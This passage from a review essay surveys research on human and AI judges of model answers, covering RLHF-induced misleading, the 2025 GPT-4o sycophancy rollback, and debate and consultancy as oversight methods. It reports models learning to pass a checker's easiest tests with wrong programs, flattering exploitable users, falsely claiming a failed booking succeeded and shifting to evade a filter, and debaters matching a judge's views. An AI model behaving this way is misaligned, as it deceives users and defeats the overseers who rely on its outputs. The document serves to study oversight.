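The models' accuracy barely improved, so training had mainly made their wrong answers more convincing. The judges put in effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so the experiment can't show how much extra time would have helped.

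The programming result shows how a model can learn to exploit a checker's habits. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

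Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, so the model usually couldn't learn the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded.

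Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with the full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the original decline may also have depended on the older model.

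The researchers did not repeat the human judging, the other reading experiment, or the programming experiment. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that many companies still train on shortened texts, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point is reasonable for some rating work, but a company that wants correct answers would try to avoid both shortened texts and rushed raters. The approval figures are still good evidence that people struggled to judge these particular models, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such models.

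### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

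Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The testers' concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem after launch. The episode is therefore better evidence against relying on quick approval than against listening to users.

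It also can't show how much the thumbs data contributed, because the update changed how the model used memory and recent data as well, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Learning whom to flatter

Users differ in how easily a model can win their approval, and a model can learn to tell them apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Only some of these users approved of replies that encouraged these urges.

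The chatbot learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement while still giving the others sensible advice, even when only 2% of users were in the first group. It distinguished the groups by how users described themselves. Those in the first group came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted in versions where the clues were less obvious.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Since users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Such a user knows what they want but cannot tell until later whether they got it.

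Williams and colleagues then had a second AI model check the training data and remove harmful conversations. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them, which the second model was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as up to 75% of the data, did little to change the therapy chatbot's behaviour. It did improve scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those scores are averages and can easily miss behaviour that appears with only one user in fifty.

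The researchers designed the simulated users in these experiments to reward bad behaviour, so the results can't show how often real users would do the same. But the experiments do point to an advantage of separate raters. A model may have a lot of information about a user, but it normally has none about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that are common among raters. Raters lose some of this protection if they chat with the model before judging it, because the conversation reveals something about them.

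### Rating after the purchase

People who will bear the consequences of an answer usually rate it before those consequences occur, although having a stake is supposed to make them judge it more carefully. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people rate answers later.

The researchers trained shopping assistants in two ways. One assistant learned from ratings made straight after the conversation. For the other, a language model simulated what the customer would do and how it would turn out before the rating was made. The rating could then take into account, for example, that a customer who needed an 8K television had bought one without 8K. The simulated outcome didn't depend on what the assistant had said about the product, so the assistant couldn't improve its rating by describing the product falsely.

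In both cases, a language model played the customer during training. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the finished assistants to shop for products with hidden features. The participants rated the assistant out of five, learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and then rated the assistant again. True utility was −1 for a purchase that failed to meet the requirements, 0 for buying nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

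| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Customers' first ratings were almost the same for an assistant that helped and for one that left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. Only the second ratings showed the difference. The same customers rated both times, so their second ratings were more accurate because of what they had learned in between.

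This weakens the argument that users judge well because they bear the consequences. A patient who rates a chatbot's advice before taking the medicine has a lot at stake but knows no more about the result than a paid rater does. Seeing the result is what helps, and a company can also show it to someone with nothing at stake. The model that played the customer during training bore no consequences, yet the ratings it gave after seeing the result produced the better assistant. The study did not test whether human outsiders who saw the result would judge as well as the customers.

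Waiting to collect ratings has limits too. The researchers gave participants requirements to shop for, and participants learned at once whether they had met them. Outside an experiment, the effects of bad financial advice may take years to appear. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing new, so anyone the assistant had wrongly put off a good product would never find out. Later ratings are therefore probably better at exposing bad recommendations than missed opportunities.

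### Users and experts compared

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three large collections of human choices between model answers. For each collection, it calculates how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. A positive figure means that people tended to choose the answer that sided more with the user.

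| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers told to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

(The figures are percentage points. Moral claims here include claims about relationships with other people.)

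The users' choices look worst when someone makes an invalid moral claim, which is where agreement does the most harm. The contrast is much weaker elsewhere. Crowdworkers favoured agreeable answers slightly more than users did overall, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. But a model trained on many valid claims may still learn that agreement in general earns rewards.

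The three groups also judged different answers to different prompts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of being a user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was, though the grader matched the human majority on 92% of examples in one check.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had two clinically trained annotators and 94 members of the public judge the same GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. They looked for several kinds of behaviour, including endorsement, which meant siding with the poster's view of events or of other people. Both annotators saw endorsement in 30 cases, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of those (60%).

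The lay raters also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed the writer's view more often. As with the shopping assistants, asking about general helpfulness did not reveal an important difference.

The experts agreed only moderately on endorsement, and the 60% figure covers only the cases where they agreed. Endorsement isn't always a mistake, since some writers have been treated badly. The lay raters were judging replies to strangers. People in distress might be even less likely to notice that a reply is taking their side, or they might be more likely to notice because they know their account is one-sided. The study doesn't show which.

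A smaller medical comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople gave three chatbots similarly favourable ratings, but their ratings sometimes ran opposite to those of five physicians. For example, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate. With Gemini, though, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. Fifteen raters are too few to settle much, but patients can't use accurate advice they don't understand, so their ratings still provide information that physicians' ratings lack.

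People with experience of a problem can also see faults in advice about it. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied LLM answers to questions about partners who use technology to spy on or harass someone. Experts judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. For example, they noticed that a model had suggested a VPN, which hides internet traffic, to people worried about spyware on their phones. In a survey of 114 people who had experienced such abuse, some said the answers were too long to follow or would cost too much to carry out, and some warned that following the advice could make an abuser escalate.

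These studies suggest that experts are better at spotting false or overly agreeable answers, while users can say whether advice is clear and workable. None shows that having asked the question makes someone a better or worse judge of the answer. Researchers could test this by having experts mark the errors in a set of answers, then having people rate answers to their own questions and to other people's. A second rating a month later would show how much of any difference disappears once people know how things turned out.

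### Combining the ratings

Laboratories can combine several kinds of judge. In a 2025 account, OpenAI says it trains models on several signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The account does not give the weight of each signal. A search found no 2026 statement from a laboratory explaining how it weighs users' ratings against those of raters or experts.

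How much weight each judge gets matters most when the judges disagree. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to add tests for sycophancy. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when trials with users look good, so the separate verifiers would now prevail over the users.

Another approach, which Shapira and colleagues propose, is to lower an answer's score whenever it agrees with a user's false belief, by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This requires detecting such agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer only hints at it.

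*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tests a similar penalty in a reward model built from readable criteria, so that people can see what it rewards. The reward model learned from choices made by Gemma, an AI model following written principles that discourage sycophancy. It still learned to favour sycophantic answers, so replacing human judges with an AI had not removed the bias. Strong penalties reduced the influence of users' stated opinions on the ratings but did not eliminate it. Such a penalty also works only against a bias that somebody has already identified, and in April 2025 even OpenAI's expert testers had not identified what was bothering them.

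## Judges in AI debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. They hoped that when two systems argue for opposite answers, lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

The judge has two protections that an ordinary user lacks: the judge has no personal stake in the answer, and need not know which answer the AI would have given if simply asked. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together is about to take them, and sees the chatbot's answer before checking it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy, the method researchers usually compare with debate.

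### How a debate works

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge saw a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and estimated the probability of each. Each debater wrote an opening statement for an assigned answer without seeing the other's statement, and then they took turns replying. They could quote short passages from the story, and the software marked these quotes as genuine. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either asked for another round or ended the debate.

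The judge's score was:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who reaches 80% on the right answer after continuing twice scores −0.42. A judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops scores −1, and one who gives the right answer only 5% scores about −4.3. The formula rewards judges for reporting honest probabilities and for continuing only when another round is worth the penalty. But judges earned the same hourly pay whatever they scored, so their scores affected only their place on a leaderboard.

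### One adviser or two

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The researchers assign the answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time.

Michael and colleagues had 19 people act as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is no real difference. GPT-4 was less convincing than people when it argued for the wrong answer in consultancy. Judges were still right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

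In 52% of the consultancies with human advisers where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This resembles an omission error, because the judge has to think of the right question unprompted. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring up the missing evidence. But in 46% of the debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument.

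Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, whereas more persuasive consultants made it less accurate because they improved more at defending wrong answers. The judge in these comparisons was GPT-4-Turbo, so they don't show that people would react the same way. Michael and colleagues' human judges were less accurate with skilled human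 consultants than with GPT-4 (74% compared with 80%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

This result is worrying for anyone who checks a chatbot's answer by questioning the chatbot. But a more capable chatbot is also wrong less often, and an experiment that fixes the error rate at 50% can't show which effect is larger.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with language models as the only judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped most judges when the debaters had a source text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it brought little or no benefit. Judges did better when they could read the source text themselves than with any debate about it. A developer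 who can run a piece of code may likewise learn more from running it than from hearing two agents argue about it.

It is also unclear how well debate will work as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that stronger AI judges did better, while stronger debaters made little difference. But the questions did not get harder, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

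### When the AI picks its own side

Open consultancy, in which the AI argues for its own answer, is the closest match to ordinary use, because few people would consult an adviser who is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues estimated its effect from the consultancies in which the AI was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

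The judges were about equally convinced when the AI had chosen the right answer and when it had chosen the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues also studied open debate, where the AI defends its preferred answer against an opponent. With the opponent, judges did somewhat worse when the AI was right and much better when it was wrong.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose it is right with probability p, and that adding an opponent costs the judge *a* points of accuracy on questions the AI gets right and gains *b* points on those it gets wrong. Overall accuracy rises only if:

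(1 − p)·b > p·a

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for any check to improve on accepting all its answers. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a check raises overall accuracy only if the accuracy it gains on the AI's wrong answers is more than about five times the accuracy it loses on the right ones. At 95%, the gain has to be more than 19 times the loss. A hospital might still accept lower overall accuracy if following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

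Kenton and colleagues reused consultancies in which the AI was assigned an answer to argue for, so their judges had no particular reason to think it believed what it was arguing. Chatbot users usually assume that the AI believes what it tells them.

### Judges who know what the AI thinks

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who were told that the AI was right most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the participants could also read the model's arguments for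 both options before the conversation.

Talking to the model helped, but participants were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model (75%), so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong (38%), but missed it in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they lost more correct answers than they gained.

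People were 73% accurate overall when they had the arguments for both sides and 69% accurate without them, which is not a significant difference. The arguments did make people more accurate on the quarter of questions the model got wrong, with no sign of a matching loss on the rest. If the whole 4-point gap came from those questions, the benefit there would be about 16 percentage points. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

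The two arguments did not respond to each other, which makes this closer to what *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls double consultancy than to a debate. Perhaps a judge gets some of the benefit of debate just from seeing a case for the other answer, even without rebuttals.

The model's weaknesses may have helped people catch its errors. In 20 of the 72 successful cases, the model argued for the right answer despite getting the question wrong earlier. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. A consistently wrong model would give people fewer such clues.

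### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better evidence. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar topics. For each question, the freelancers stated their confidence, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, stated their confidence again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly.

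After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. They would have done just as well by accepting GPT-4's answers without checking them. Experts thought only about 40% of the points on the list were likely to help, which may be why it didn't improve accuracy.

Doing research also made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Someone who confirms one claim in an explanation may start to trust its conclusion, although a wrong answer can contain many true claims.

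That's plausible, but the study can't separate it from another explanation. Some questions may have led people to the wrong answer whether or not an AI had suggested it, as some patients' symptoms did in the simulated consultations in Spain. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often people who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer reached the same wrong conclusion. Ten people did the research without an AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them beat all 106 freelancers, with about 90% and 88%, but two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the answer first did harm.

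Hiding the AI's answer from a judge may not be enough, because the judge can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy. For example, a judge asked whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals knows what the model would say and may be inclined to believe it.

### What people already knew

These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts had helped.

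Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found little sign of this on the factual questions. People who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the reading comprehension questions, the number of messages made no difference.

They suspect that people answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. This can work very well without any checking. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and the model is right on 70% of the rest. Together they get 82% right, even though the person never catches the model's errors on unfamiliar questions. The message counts don't prove this happened, because people probably also talk longer about harder questions. But if it did, the benefit should shrink as models come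 to know more of what people know.

That is bad news for someone supervising an AI that knows more than they do. It is less of a problem for the developer in the online shop, who knows about the deliberate repeat orders, which the agent can't learn about from general training, however good it becomes. The argument for having the person who acts on the output also check it depends on this kind of knowledge, and the experiments with fictional stories and obscure grammar were designed to exclude it.

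### Judges with views of their own

Michael and colleagues chose stories about which the judges had no opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a topic on which the judges already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one assigned side in consultancies.

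Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

The consultancy results show how a single adviser affects someone who already has an opinion.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
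|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer talked judges out of a correct opinion about half the time. When the judge already held the same wrong answer as the consultant, the judge rarely switched to the right one.

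These figures also allow a rough estimate of how accurate judges would be with a better consultant. If the consultant were right 75% of the time instead of half, and judges reacted in the same way, about 72% of their final answers would be right, slightly more than in the debates. At 90%, the figure would be about 79%. The estimate assumes that a real AI's mistakes would be no harder to spot than assigned ones, so it probably overstates how accurate judges would be. Still, it suggests that much of debate's advantage here came from comparing it with a consultant who was wrong half the time.

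*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

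The statistically significant rise after debate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the debate group happened to start below 50% and even random guessing the second time would have raised its score. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. A final accuracy of 57.6% also isn't clearly better than random guessing.

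Carro and colleagues also had some judges discuss the debate in small groups. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Combining judges' separate votes gave an accuracy of 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time, and if three such judges erred independently, their majority would be right about 67% of the time. So adding judges helped less than it would have if their errors were independent, and the same was true of adding checkers in several of the experiments on crews and models.

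Replacing the human judge with a model did not reliably help. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant.

An AI that knows its judge's opinions may also choose its side to match them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gave AI judges personas whose opinions conflicted with the debating model's beliefs. Models tended to argue for the position that suited the judge's persona instead of their earlier one. Carro and colleagues hid the judges' beliefs from the debaters, but a chatbot can often infer a user's opinion from how the user phrases a question.

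### Judges with something at stake

None of the experiments described here compared judges who had to act on the answer with judges who did not. The closest comparison comes from Recchia and colleagues' second study, which offered its last 39 freelancers a $15 bonus for each correct answer, on top of $17.50 per question. They were about as accurate as the others, and they too became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing research. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time, so its effect is hard to isolate.

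A bonus also differs from a user's stake because it pays the same whichever answer is right, whereas someone with a headache and two packets of pills would like to hear that the pills are safe together. A fair test would have some people judge an answer that determines how they spend their own money, and others judge it on their behalf. Within each group, half would see the AI's own answer first and half would see a case for each side. The test would measure separately how much having a stake and knowing the AI's view reduce accuracy.

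A user can get one of the judge's protections on their own by asking the chatbot for the best case that the medicines are safe together and the best case that they aren't, before asking for its own answer. People who could do something like this in Recchia and colleagues' first study did better on the questions the model got wrong. Asking for both cases first wouldn't work for a patch, because the code already shows what the agent chose. It also wouldn't stop the user from hoping for a particular answer. Only someone else can check without that hope, and these experiments don't measure how much difference that makes.
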